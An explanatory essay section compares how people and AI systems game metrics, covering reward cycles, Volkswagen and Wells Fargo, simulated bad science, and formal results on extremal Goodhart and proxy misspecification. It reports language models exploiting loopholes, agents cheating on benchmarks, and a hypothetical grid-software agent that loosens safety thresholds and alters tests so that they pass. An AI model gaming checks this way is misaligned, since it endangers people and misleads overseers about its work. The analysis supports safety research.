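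### Rewards as messages and rewards as income

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes a dog owner who wants their dog, Fido, to walk along a garden path and into the house. The owner gives Fido a biscuit for every step towards the door. Fido ends up indoors if he takes each biscuit to mean "yes, that way". But if he only wants biscuits, he can get more of them by repeatedly stepping back and walking forward again, without ever going in.

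Invented numbers show why this pays. Suppose that Fido is two steps from the house, that each forward step earns 1 point, and that a step back costs 0.5. Going straight in earns 2 points, after which the game is over. Stepping back and forward again earns an extra half point every time. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, but this doesn't rescue the owner. If each point is worth 10% less for every step of delay, going straight in is worth 1.9 and walking back and forth forever is worth

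$$\frac{1 - 0.9 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 2.9$$

Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle. The owner can remove it by penalizing steps back more heavily, or by giving a reward only at the door.

If people thought of rewards as income for the learner, we would expect them to avoid creating these loops, or to remove them once the learner started going around them. Ho and colleagues tested this in three sets of experiments in which people trained virtual dogs. In some experiments the dog improved on a fixed schedule, and in others a real learning algorithm controlled it. Participants strongly tended to use rewards to signal which actions were right, which is the kind of teaching that creates loops.

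Because the participants were teachers, the experiments show how people give rewards, not how they respond to them. The experiments in *Punishment* cover the receiving side. People looked for the message in a punishment, and they expected one that made the message clear but left the offender no worse off to work as well as one that made the offender worse off. Neither set of experiments compared people and algorithms as learners on the same task. A person paid on commission might well walk back and forth to collect rewards.

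The dog experiments do support the claim that people who set metrics tend to write rewards for a reader who will fill in the purpose. Most people do fill it in, which may be why careless metrics often work with people. Given the same metric, a learner that simply maximizes reward has no incentive to follow whatever the setter left unstated.

Language models are good at working out what people mean, but understanding an intention does not ensure that a model acts on it. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes (2025)* tested models whose system instructions gave them a goal that conflicted with a user's ambiguous request. For example, a user might ask for "some" of a thing, plainly meaning more than one, and the model could satisfy the wording by giving exactly one. Models did exploit such loopholes, which requires noticing the ambiguity. People do this too, so the behaviour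 does not clearly distinguish AI systems from people. But it does mean that a better grasp of language won't by itself give AI systems the restraint that people get from understanding a metric's purpose.

### Keeping several goals in balance

Satiation and competing motives both depend on attending to more than one thing. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models do this over long runs of repeated decisions. Some tasks imitated biological needs, such as an animal's need for water, where too much can be harmful as well as too little. Others imitated economic goals, where more is always better but each addition is worth less, so it makes sense to spread effort across several goals.

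Models often began well, and some performed well to the end of the run. In other runs, they began partway through to ignore the target level and push a quantity ever higher, or to pursue one goal and neglect the rest. They usually did not recover after such a change. Simple confusion is an unlikely explanation, because the models had been doing the task correctly and so evidently understood it.

This is suggestive evidence that such models lack a stable equivalent of satiation. But there was no human comparison group, and people who make a hundred near-identical decisions in a row also get bored and careless. A long record of similar choices may also lead a model to continue its own recent pattern. If its last five actions each increased something, the sixth may do so because the model is imitating them rather than pursuing a higher score. That would still be a dangerous failure in a deployed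 system, though it would have little to do with strong optimization.

### Obeying an instruction is different from finding the cheat

To exploit a metric without prompting, a person or an AI system has to notice a gap, work out how to use it and decide to go ahead. The instructions in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues covered the first two steps, so the experiments compared only willingness, while the worry about AI is largely about finding exploits. An optimizer that finds many exploits could do a great deal of harm even if it refused to use most of them, whereas a fully willing one that finds none would do little.

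AI agents find and take shortcuts that nobody told them to take. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents and found overall cheating rates from 11% to 78%. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports cheating in 57% of runs across seven agents. These figures cover only AI agents, and no study from 2026 appears to have given people and AI agents the same gameable task and left both to discover the flaw. Nobody knows, therefore, what share of programmers or analysts would do the same.

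Recent work does compare people with models on other tasks, but it gives no simple ranking. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines (2026)* gathers fifteen studies of strategic games. In the dictator game, where one player decides how to split a sum with another who has no say, GPT-3.5 was fairer than people typically are. In the beauty contest, where players try to guess a fixed fraction, often two-thirds, of the average guess, the models came closer than people to the game-theoretic answer. The first result suggests less effort to maximize the score, and the second suggests more skill at doing so. The same system could do both, so the hypothesis that AI pushes harder than people is too imprecise to test.

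More time to think can affect people and language models in opposite ways. People tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave language models realistic dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, and found that reasoning before answering made the models more honest, across several model families and sizes. The reasoning text often predicted the final answer poorly, so the arguments in it do not fully explain the effect. The models were not trying to raise a score over many attempts, however, and a model that recommends the honest course in a written dilemma might still take a shortcut after many failed tests.

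A fair experiment would give people and AI agents the same ordinary task with a flaw in its scoring, tell neither group about the flaw, and record separately who noticed it and who used it. If people noticed it as often as the agents but used it less, norms would explain the difference. If people rarely noticed it, limited search would explain the difference, and their low rate of using the flaw would offer no reassurance about an agent that searches harder. The researchers would also have to decide what counts as equal effort. In an hour, a person might try three approaches and an agent three hundred. Matching them by time would therefore let the agent search more, while matching them by attempts would remove much of the difference in optimization pressure that the experiment is meant to measure.

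## When institutions and competition push hard

The evidence on how hard people pursue metrics comes mostly from individuals, such as someone rolling a die, wearing a step counter or altering a class's answer sheets. But companies, professions and school systems pursue metrics too, with thousands of people trying things and copying whatever scores well. If these count as part of the human record, people already have long experience of strong optimization. Robert Miles sets out a popular version of this objection in the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Corporations outperform individuals at many mental tasks and pursue profit rather than the good of humanity, so on this view they are already "a kind of misaligned superintelligence".

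### A thousand people who copy the best score

Copying can turn weak individual searches into a strong collective one. In the invented pool of options described earlier, one option in 10,000 is an exploit, and a person who tries ten options and keeps the top scorer gets an average true value of 1.53. Suppose 1,000 people each try ten options, compare scores, and all adopt the highest scorer. Together they search 10,000 options, though each person does no extra searching. There is a 63% chance that they find an exploit, and if they do, everyone adopts it. The expected true value per person falls from 1.53 to −4.90. Without copying, an exploit would harm about one person in the 1,000 on average.

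Copying usually spreads more gradually than this. Suppose each person sees only nine other people's scores, copies the best of the ten, counting their own, and then repeats this with nine new people. If the groups never overlap, each round multiplies the number of options each choice was selected from by ten.

| Rounds of copying | Options behind each choice | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.53 |
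| 1 | 100 | 2.38 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 10,000 | −4.90 |

The first round makes people better off, and after the second they are still better off than when they started, so anyone who judged the practice by these two rounds would recommend a third.

The example leaves out one important protection. People can often see how things turned out for a neighbour, and they won't copy someone whose high score has plainly ruined them. This protection fails when the harm comes late or falls on somebody else, such as a customer or a reader.

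### Selection without intent

Science is a useful case because a false finding can help the career of whoever published it. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) presents a computer model in which research methods get worse even though no scientist cheats or responds to incentives.

The model has 100 labs. Each has a level of effort $e$, from 1 to 100, which stands for the care it takes to avoid false positives. Careful work is slow, so a lab starts a new study in any time step with probability $1 - 0.2\log_{10} e$. Each lab also has a power $W$, the probability that it detects a true hypothesis when it tests one. Its false-positive rate is

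$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1 + (1-W)e}$$

The results below assume that one new hypothesis in ten is true, that labs can publish positive but not negative results on new hypotheses, that statistical power is fixed at 0.8, and that there are no replication studies.

| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 time steps | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (the starting level) | 5% | 7.8 | 36% |
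| 15 | 20% | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

At the end of each step, one lab closes and a new one opens. The program draws ten labs at random, and the one with the most career credit becomes the parent of the new lab, which inherits the parent's methods with occasional small changes. When effort can change, it falls and false discoveries multiply. Each choice of a parent is a best-of-10 selection, which is weak by the standards of AI training. But the cumulative selection is strong, because the simulation repeats the choice up to a million times and each round builds on the last.

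Whether this counts as a change of sign depends on the goal. A lab with an effort of 1 publishes about 1.6 times as many true findings as a lab with an effort of 75, along with 21 times as many false ones. The low-effort lab does better if the goal is the number of true findings, but far worse if the goal is a literature that people can rely on.

Replication slowed the decline in effort in Smaldino and McElreath's model but did not prevent it. Labs could publish every replication, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had earned for that finding. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still ended near the bottom. Careful labs could score higher on average, but a few careless labs were lucky enough to escape detection, and those had the highest scores of all. The top scorer in each group of ten becomes the parent, so the highest scores affect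 the next generation more than the average does.

In a 2023 correction, Smaldino and McElreath report a coding error that kept every lab's replication rate at its starting value in runs where the rate should have evolved. They say their conclusions stand. The error should not affect the runs with 50% replication, because the rate was meant to stay fixed in those runs. Other researchers independently rebuilt the model in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*.

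The evidence from real science fits the model only loosely. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times out of four. The model predicts that power should decline, but there was no clear decline over the period. There was no improvement either, despite repeated calls for it. Power may already have been about as low as journals would tolerate, or hiring committees and colleagues may also reward good work. Smaldino and McElreath accept that such rewards can be enough to maintain quality in some fields.

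### What drives a proxy away from its goal, and what holds it back

The labs in the model don't need bad motives, and *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* extends this point to brains and evolution. John, Caldwell and colleagues describe every case with the same four parts. A regulator has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select agents. The regulator can be a government, a market or a peahen choosing a mate, and the agents can be employees, companies or peacocks.

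They hold that pressure towards failure arises under two conditions. The proxy must have consequences for the agents, and there must be ways to raise it that don't serve the goal. Higher stakes increase the pressure. So, probably, does complexity, because a complicated system offers more routes to a high score, and the routes that bypass the goal are often the cheap ones. (They note that nobody has rigorously tested the part about complexity.)

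In the brain, dopamine is a rough signal of how much an action is worth, and addictive drugs raise the signal directly. In some birds and fish, females prefer redder males because red pigment tends to indicate health. Some male birds have evolved feather structures that make them look redder without more pigment. Newborn opossums race to their mother's teats, and in one observed litter 18 competed for 13 places. A weak newborn that has put its growth into strong forearms can beat a healthier one.

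These examples are relevant to AI because shame and fatigue do not limit evolution, yet most animal signals still carry some information. John and colleagues suggest that the main limit is selection on the regulator. A female who chooses mates by worthless signals leaves fewer descendants, and a company that pays staff for useless activity loses money and may go bankrupt. Some signals are also hard to fake because they depend physically on the quality they indicate. Where the regulator faces no such selection, as in some public institutions, the proxy can drift far from its goal and stay there.

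Employers can also limit metric-chasing by weakening incentives. In economists' models of pay, the more an employee can distort a measure, the less an employer should tie pay to it. This helps explain why so many firms pay fixed wages instead of rewarding measured performance. Human metric-chasing may therefore have been mild partly because employers saw the danger and chose weak incentives.

A commentary published with the article rejects its account of the rat bounty in colonial Hanoi, where residents, who were paid per tail, released tailless rats to breed and farmed others. John and colleagues treat this as a textbook proxy failure. The commentary holds that the count of dead rats was one of many exploitative practices in a project to build an ideal new France in Asia, not a faulty proxy. It attributes the general problem to the belief that a single standard could ever represent an idea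 such as hygiene. On that view, a gentler bounty would have led to fewer farmed rats but would not have addressed the main wrong.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how far a company can go to satisfy a single measure. In 2006, the US was tightening its limits on nitrogen oxides, which are gases that damage the lungs. According to the facts Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, supervisors realised that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new limits and attract enough buyers. Engineers instead wrote software that recognised the official laboratory test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation lists the clues the software used, including the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been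 running.

By the agency's figures, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount on the road. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 affected cars in the US, and by its own count 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. The deception lasted about nine years, counting from the first design work. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit group, began to expose it in 2014 when they published measurements from three diesel cars driven on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens among them emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit. The company gave regulators false explanations for more than a year before it admitted the deception.

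The cars only had to meet a fixed emissions limit, so this failure did not involve an endless race for a higher score. As with the satisficer described earlier, a fixed limit protects people only if ordinary options can meet it. Once the engineers had ruled out every honest design that would sell, most of the remaining options were forms of cheating. They understood the test and built something to defeat it, rather than stumbling on the exploit by trying thousands of designs at random.

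### Wells Fargo's unauthorized accounts

The American bank Wells Fargo wanted customers to bring it more of their business, so it judged its branches by the number of accounts and other products they sold to each customer. Managers set sales targets that many employees could not reach honestly. According to the US Justice Department's 2020 settlement with the bank, thousands of employees responded between 2002 and 2016 by opening accounts without customers' consent. Some forged signatures, and some moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them look active.

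In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit cards may have been unauthorized. A wider review that the bank commissioned and published in 2017 raised the total to as many as 3.5 million of the 165 million accounts opened since 2009.

That is about 2%, so on this count nearly all the accounts were real. The percentage understates the problem, because employees also talked customers into products they did not need. Even so, it is far lower than at Volkswagen, where the test result was misleading for every affected car. The fees on the accounts identified in 2016 came to about $2.4 million, while the 2020 settlement cost the bank $3 billion. Chasing the metric did eventually do the bank more harm than good, but mainly because outsiders found out.

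The *Los Angeles Times* described the sales pressure in 2013, the city attorney sued the bank in 2015, and federal penalties followed in 2016. The Justice Department found that senior managers in the bank's retail business knew about the practice as early as 2002.

The two cases support the objection. Both were severe, both involved people pushing hard, and in both the metric looked healthy for years. Treating John and Shelley's holiday as typical of the human record leaves out much of that record.

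### Efficiency as a source of pressure

Institutions can also push harder without anyone caring more about the score. In *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2022) argues that this happens whenever they get better at pursuing a proxy. The argument starts from overfitting. Developers train a model on a limited set of examples but want it to do well on new ones. At first, training improves its performance on both. If training continues too long, the model starts to fit accidents of the training examples, so it keeps improving on those while getting worse on new ones.

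Sohl-Dickstein calls this change from benefit to harm the strong version of Goodhart's law. The essay's main social example is standardized testing. Tracking pupils' scores centrally leads schools to teach test-taking at the expense of broader skills, which can make education worse overall even though the policy seems sensible.

If this is right, older human cases understate the danger even for human institutions, since a school board with a national database can apply more pressure than one with paper records. But the argument has much weaker support for social institutions than for machine learning. Developers detect overfitting by testing a model on examples they have held back, whereas a school system rarely has a second measure of education that nobody is trying to raise. The decline is not inevitable in machine learning either, since very large models often overfit less than smaller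 ones.

Sohl-Dickstein suggests borrowing remedies from machine learning, such as stopping early or adding randomness. A 2019 follow-up to the bad-science model, *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, tested a similar idea by awarding grants at random among proposals that passed a check on their methods. This slowed the decline in simulated research quality, especially when labs could also publish negative results. Much of the benefit comes from the check, because it rewards rigour directly, while the lottery removes the advantage of being the most prolific lab.

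### People who refuse, leak and tire

In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, Yudkowsky replies to the comparison with companies. He argues, in part, that companies are much stronger than individuals only at tasks that people can do in parallel. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it would not have played much better than its best player. But thousands of engineers can divide the work of designing an airliner, and the result is far better than any one of them could produce.

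This is a large concession, because many people can often search for ways to raise a metric at the same time. A thousand bank employees can each try a different trick, and the tricks that work will spread. Companies are probably worse at finding an exploit that requires one mind to hold many details at once.

The other part of the reply is that the people in a company don't all want the same things. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of personal liability, and some companies behave as if their managers were too lazy to compete. Arbital grants that companies such as tobacco firms have done great harm, but notes that even their employees would refuse some orders. The AI system in the standard thought experiment, which cares only about making paperclips, would have no employees to refuse its orders.

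Volkswagen's own account offers some support for this. Engineers objected to the software in 2006, and a supervisor told them to carry on and not get caught. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told a Californian official that the cars behaved differently during tests. A secret is much harder to keep when more people know it. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. Ten people would have about a 40% chance of keeping it for nine years, but a hundred people would have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance. A thousand copies of one AI model would not give the same protection, since they share the same dispositions and might all stay silent.

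The Wells Fargo case shows the limits of the reply. Thousands of people knew and many complained, but the practice lasted for over a decade because the managers who heard the complaints depended on the same sales figures. Leaks help only if they reach someone willing and able to act. Refusal does nothing in the kind of process that Smaldino and McElreath modelled, because their scientists, despite having complete integrity, never face a decision that looks wrong.

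Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, challenges the wider argument that advanced AI will destroy humanity by replacing "AI system" with "corporation" throughout it. Corporations also pursue goals that differ from humanity's and are far more powerful than any individual, yet few people expect them to end the world. If corporations are safe because they consist of people, or because they are not clever or coherent enough, then the argument about AI needs to include those factors. The reply about refusal and leaks is an attempt to supply one of those factors.

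### Strength or values

If people refuse because they care about things the metric leaves out, then institutions may differ from AI systems in their values rather than in how hard they push. *An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith 2024) explores a line of thought in which nearly everything depends on how hard the optimizer pushes. It starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, so an extreme optimizer with slightly wrong values would create a future with almost nothing of worth in it. The best formal support Carlsmith has found for this claim is extremal Goodhart. Two sets of values can agree about every situation anyone has met, but they may disagree in the vastly larger space that an extreme optimizer searches. The world that scores highest on the slightly wrong values might then be no better, by the right values, than a world picked at random.

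The argument isn't limited to particular differences in values, so it seems to apply between people too. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most everyday choices. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

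Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do much better with such power than a paperclip maximizer would, and he does not endorse the bleakest version of this. But he concludes that much of the problem comes from imagining any agent as an all-powerful dictator. People live together partly because they share values and partly because checks and balances mean they don't have to find out what their neighbours would do with absolute power. If so, the human record is mild partly because any one person has had so little power.

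In the replies to Carlsmith's essay, one reader objects that, by the same reasoning, ordinary population growth would threaten everyone already alive. Another answers that the argument concerns extremes far from ordinary life. In ordinary life, people's interests overlap heavily. For example, nearly everyone wants the atmosphere to keep its oxygen.

Grace doubts that small differences in values lead to catastrophe, even when the optimizer is very powerful. People's values already differ, so human values cover a range. An AI system whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than another person in charge. Yudkowsky's examples of fragility also remove a whole component of human value, such as the dislike of boredom, so they are little evidence of what would happen if every component were slightly wrong.

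An invented case supports the distinction. Alice and Bob each value a world by $a^w g^{1-w}$, where $a$ and $g$ are the shares of resources that go to art and to gardens, and $w$ is the weight on art. Alice's $w$ is 0.55 and Bob's is 0.45. If Alice controls everything and optimizes perfectly, she gives 55% to art, and Bob gets 98% of the value he would have got by choosing for himself. But if Alice's weight on gardens were zero, she would build none, and Bob's value would be zero. Alice optimizes equally hard in both cases, so strong optimization produces the catastrophe only when their values differ in the wrong way. The example favors Grace's view, however, because it has only two goods and both people know what they are. Carlsmith worries about differences that nobody can see until the search goes far beyond familiar cases.

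Grace expects AI systems to learn human values about as well as they learn human faces. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but a system trained on many photographs almost never does. The comparison is more useful for judging how close the learned values would be to ours than for predicting what would happen if a system maximized them. A generated face is a typical sample of what the system has learned, and producing one takes little optimization. When researchers instead search for the image that a classifier most confidently labels as some object, they can get patterns that no person would recognize as that object.

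## Why strong pressure can turn a good proxy into a harmful one

Searching for the image that a classifier scores highest can produce a meaningless pattern, because the search can move beyond the images for which the score tracks what people see. Theorists have two main explanations for this effect, which is called extremal Goodhart. At very high scores, the proxy's errors may affect the score more than the goal does. Raising the proxy may also use resources that other parts of the goal need.

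### When the highest scores are mostly error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy $M$ as the true goal $G$ plus an error $\xi$:

$$M = G + \xi$$

As someone keeps a smaller and smaller top fraction of the options, ranked by $M$, the effect on the goal depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. They become rare extremely fast under a bell curve but remain fairly common under a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law.

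In an invented example, the goal is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error is independent of it. The table shows the average goal among options with a given proxy score for three kinds of error, each with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The exponential error's density falls by a constant factor with every increase of 0.1. The power-law error is never below 0.1, and its density falls by a factor of 16 whenever the error doubles.

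| Proxy score | Bell-curve error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

With bell-curve error, an error of 1.1 is about 36,000 times less likely than an error of 1.0. A score of 2 would almost never happen, but an option with that score must therefore have a goal value very close to 1. With exponential error, raising the score above 1 gives no further information about the goal value. With power-law error, an option that scores 10 could have a goal value of 1 and an error of 9, or a goal value of 0 and an error of 10. The score is nearly all error in both cases, and the first combination is only about 1.5 times as likely as the second.

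This failure would not show up in ordinary data. Across all options, the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.94 for the bell-curve and exponential errors and 0.96 for the power-law error, so the proxy with power-law error, the one that fails, looks slightly better than the others. With power-law error, about one option in 20 scores 1.1 or more, one in 2,700 scores 2 or more, and one in 850,000 scores 10 or more.

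*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) sorts such results into regimes. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the highest scores mostly reflect real quality and optimization stays useful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this benign Goodhart. In the weak regime, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top options shrinks to zero, so further optimization neither helps nor harms, as with the exponential error. In the strong regime, the correlation becomes negative and further optimization lowers the goal, as with the power-law error. When both goal and error are bell curves, as in the interview example, the correlation among the top options also shrinks to zero, but very slowly, and each extra point of score still brings its discounted gain in the goal.

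The reversal can come early or very late as selection tightens. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, with heavy-tailed errors and an overall correlation of $\rho$, selecting a top fraction smaller than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ can be counterproductive. By this rule, a correlation of 0.99 would justify selecting the top 14%, but selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is only a rough guide. For the power-law error in the table, it gives a threshold of 30%, whereas the average goal of the selected group peaks at about the top 8%. In one of their examples, where both goal and error follow power laws, the reversal appeared only when they selected about the top one in four million.

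Maier and colleagues argue that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow along any of the many dimensions that a proxy leaves unconstrained. They add that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal. But the regime depends on whether large errors are more common than equally large differences in the goal, and the number of dimensions shows only that large errors are possible. People can also learn something about the tails by judging examples of a goal they cannot write down, although they would need a huge number of examples to learn about one-in-a-million options.

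### Errors that depend on the goal

With power-law error, the average goal falls towards 0.5, the average of all the options, but selecting a top fraction never brings it below that. The same is true of any error that is independent of the goal, because the better of two options with the same error has the higher proxy score. Better options are therefore at least as likely to be chosen as worse ones, so choosing the highest scorer is, on average, no worse than choosing at random. Strong pressure can remove all of a proxy's benefit, but it can make the result worse than a random choice only if the error depends on the goal, as in the pool with one exploit in 10,000, where only the worst options have errors.

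El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that a proxy's errors can do unlimited damage. In their construction, every option has a goal value of zero or less, and worse options are exponentially rarer. The error has an average of zero and the same variance at every goal value, but its tail is heavier for worse options. As selection becomes stricter, more of the highest scores come from terrible options with enormous errors, and the average goal value of the selected options falls without limit. Measuring the error's average and variance at every goal value would not reveal the problem.

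El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system that changes what its user likes. The proxy was the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds, calculated as if recommendations shifted the user's tastes less than they really do. Across random settings of the system, the correlation between the proxy and the true score was 0.8. Among 100,000 settings, the highest true score was 56,539, but the setting with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986. They do not consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show how one plausible mistake about users can put a bad setting at the top of a ranking that is fairly good overall.

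A proxy's errors also depend on the goal when the proxy leaves out part of it. If a department counts papers and ignores their quality, then the more quality an option sacrifices, the more the department overrates it.

### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied this kind of omission in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), and Neth explains and criticizes their argument. Their model represents the world as a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. Each feature has a minimum value, and raising any of them uses limited resources. The true goal depends on all the features, while the proxy increases with some and ignores the rest.

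They prove that any state that maximizes the proxy has every ignored feature at its lowest possible value. If an ignored feature were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. Spending those resources on a feature that the proxy counts would raise the proxy, so the proxy was not yet at its maximum.

In Neth's example, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ cannot be negative, and resources limit them to

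$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The true goal is happiness plus beauty, $x + y$, and the proxy is happiness alone, $x$. Maximizing the proxy drives beauty to 0 and happiness to about 4.25, so the true goal also ends at about 4.25. The true goal therefore falls from 6 if the world starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 if it starts at (2, 2). The best possible state is about (3.32, 3.32), where the true goal is about 6.64.

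Stopping early would help from either starting point. Suppose the optimizer uses any spare resources first and sacrifices beauty only when it has to.

| Stage, starting from (3, 3) | Happiness | Beauty | True goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Some beauty sacrificed | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Proxy maximized | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The optimizer gives up two points of beauty to gain the last quarter-point of happiness. When it starts from (2, 2), it passes through (4, 2), where the true goal is 6, before making the same bad trade. The couple who gave up operas for steps also traded something valuable for a higher score, but people usually stop long before giving up everything the score leaves out.

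### When maximizing the proxy is worse than doing nothing

The theorem leaves open whether maximizing the proxy is bad, because the ignored features might not matter much. To address this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called Compactness. For any given level of the true goal, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, even without the lower limits on the features. Roughly, this means that gains in one feature cannot make up for endless reductions in another. Under this condition, maximizing a proxy pushes the true goal below any given level, provided that some ignored feature can fall far enough.

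Neth objects first that the features may not be able to fall that far. The happiness-and-beauty example satisfies Compactness, yet maximizing happiness from (2, 2) is an improvement because beauty cannot go below zero. Neth's second objection is that Compactness excludes any true goal with a limit on how bad things can get. Squeezing $x + y$ into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function leaves the ranking of states unchanged, and maximizing happiness still sacrifices beauty. But Compactness no longer holds, so it cannot explain the failure.

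Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, holds when some feature the proxy ignores is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present state. Maximizing the proxy drives the feature to its minimum, so it must eventually leave things worse than they started. The condition holds at (3, 3), where the true goal is 6 and no feasible state without beauty exceeds 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), where the true goal is only 4. The condition requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, not a numerical value for each.

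Actual Balance is a better condition because it compares the result with doing nothing, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion. Anyone who knows that no achievable gain could compensate for losing all beauty already knows that losing it would be a disaster. The theorem also shows that full maximization would remove it. Neth expects the condition to hold because the present world is at least somewhat well rounded, which is plausible for many proxies but needs checking for each one.

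These results also describe only the end point of maximization, not how quickly the true goal declines or whether it rises first. They assume that the optimizer can trade any feature for any other, but a real optimizer may not control the features left out of its proxy. Neth accepts that this lack of control might prevent the failure, but thinks it would be unwise to rely on it.

### Why a capable agent can do worse than an ignorant one

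Marklund and colleagues argue that catastrophe can result from an agent's competence. They consider "consequentialist" objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. Such an objective lets a designer reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but the agent may achieve a high score in a way the designer never considered.

The argument begins with an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings or about what people want. One example is a humanoid robot controlled by a randomly initialized neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there. The robot is useless, but it leaves the world roughly as good as it was, because causing a disaster would take skill.

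Now suppose the robot is extremely capable but its objective is random, such as the score an untrained network gives to camera images. It would do everything it could to produce the highest-scoring images, which might require rearranging the world into something people could not live in. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold between the value of the useless robot and that of this capable one.

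The designer of a real objective puts some information about human preferences into it, so it is not random. But the designer has to fix the objective before knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. Identifying one safe outcome is not enough, since it may turn out to be impossible. The objective has to rank a safe outcome highest among whatever outcomes turn out to be possible, which requires a long list of safe outcomes.

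They illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. A designer could correct the objective to prevent this trick, but could not list every other trick in advance.

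Their main theorem puts a minimum on the information about human preferences that a safe objective must contain:

$$\text{information} \ge \frac{1}{p} \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}(v \,\|\, u)$$

Here a capable agent has, for each outcome, an average chance of being able to bring it about across the environments it might face, and $p$ is the largest of these averages. The safety threshold is $v$, and $u$ is slightly above the value of competently pursuing an unrelated objective. The KL divergence compares two coins that land heads with probabilities $v$ and $u$.

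In a simple version, each outcome has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, and $u$ is the share of outcomes that are safe. If one outcome in a thousand is safe and the threshold is 0.9, the KL divergence is 8.5 bits. If a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome in only one environment in a billion, a safe objective needs at least 8.5 billion bits, or about a gigabyte. An objective with more information could still be unsafe.

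### Goldilocks' Law

The agent is harmless but useless under too little optimization pressure and causes a catastrophe under too much. Marklund and colleagues use the name "Goldilocks' Law" for their result, mentioned earlier, that a suitable proxy with very little information can still beat the baseline if the pressure is low enough. The result requires only that, among the policies that look equally good to an uninformed agent, some are better than others.

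The useful range of pressure can be narrow, as it is in the pool with one exploit in 10,000. If an agent follows their formula, its average true value is about zero with no pressure and peaks at 0.37 when $\lambda$ is 0.47. It becomes negative before $\lambda$ reaches 0.7 and is −5.3 when $\lambda$ is 1.

Goldilocks' Law shows only that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist. It does not show that the proxy a company has is suitable, or how to find the right pressure, and the improvement may be tiny. It is still relevant to whether people are a good guide to AI failures, because it coherently explains how the same metric could be helpful when a person with limited abilities pursues it and disastrous when a much more capable agent does.

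### How much depends on the assumptions

The information bound assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, knowing that a blackout on Monday would be bad gives no information about whether a blackout on Tuesday would be bad. But real reward models are useful because they generalize to similar cases.

Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove a second version of the theorem. It groups outcomes so that all outcomes in a group are equally valuable and the values of different groups are independent. The quantity $p$ is now the chance that a capable agent could bring about at least one outcome in a group. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. If so, in an environment without randomness, reaching the group is no easier than reaching any one of its members.

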